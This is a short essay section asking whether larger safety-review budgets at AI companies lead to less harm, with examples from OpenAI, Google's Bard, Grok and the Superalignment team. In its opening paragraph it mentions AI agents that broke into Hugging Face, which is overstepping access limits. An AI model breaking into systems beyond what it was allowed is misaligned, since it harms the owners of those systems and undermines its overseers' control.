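### Do more resources lead to better results?

No study seems to compare developers' spending on review with the harm their products do, and the known cases don't fit a simple pattern. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff in 2026, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. At Google, two reviewers were enough to conclude that Bard wasn't ready, but their director overruled them. A larger team could have written a more detailed report, but it would have gone to the same director.

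Resources matter most for harms that are hard to see. Anyone could see the problem with Grok's pictures by looking at them, but finding out whether a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated takes months of work. A company that won't pay for that work won't have evidence of the harm, and to outsiders a product that too few people have reviewed can look the same as a safe one.

Authority can't make up for a lack of resources either. A committee that can stop a release but has no testers of its own will find it hard to justify doing so when an executive asks why.

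Budgets and authority also affect each other. Superalignment lost its best chance of getting computing power when its most influential leader lost his standing, and the managers Deng and colleagues describe hired for their products first. Reviewers who can delay a launch have leverage when they ask for another engineer. Without that power, even a large review staff depends on managers choosing to listen.
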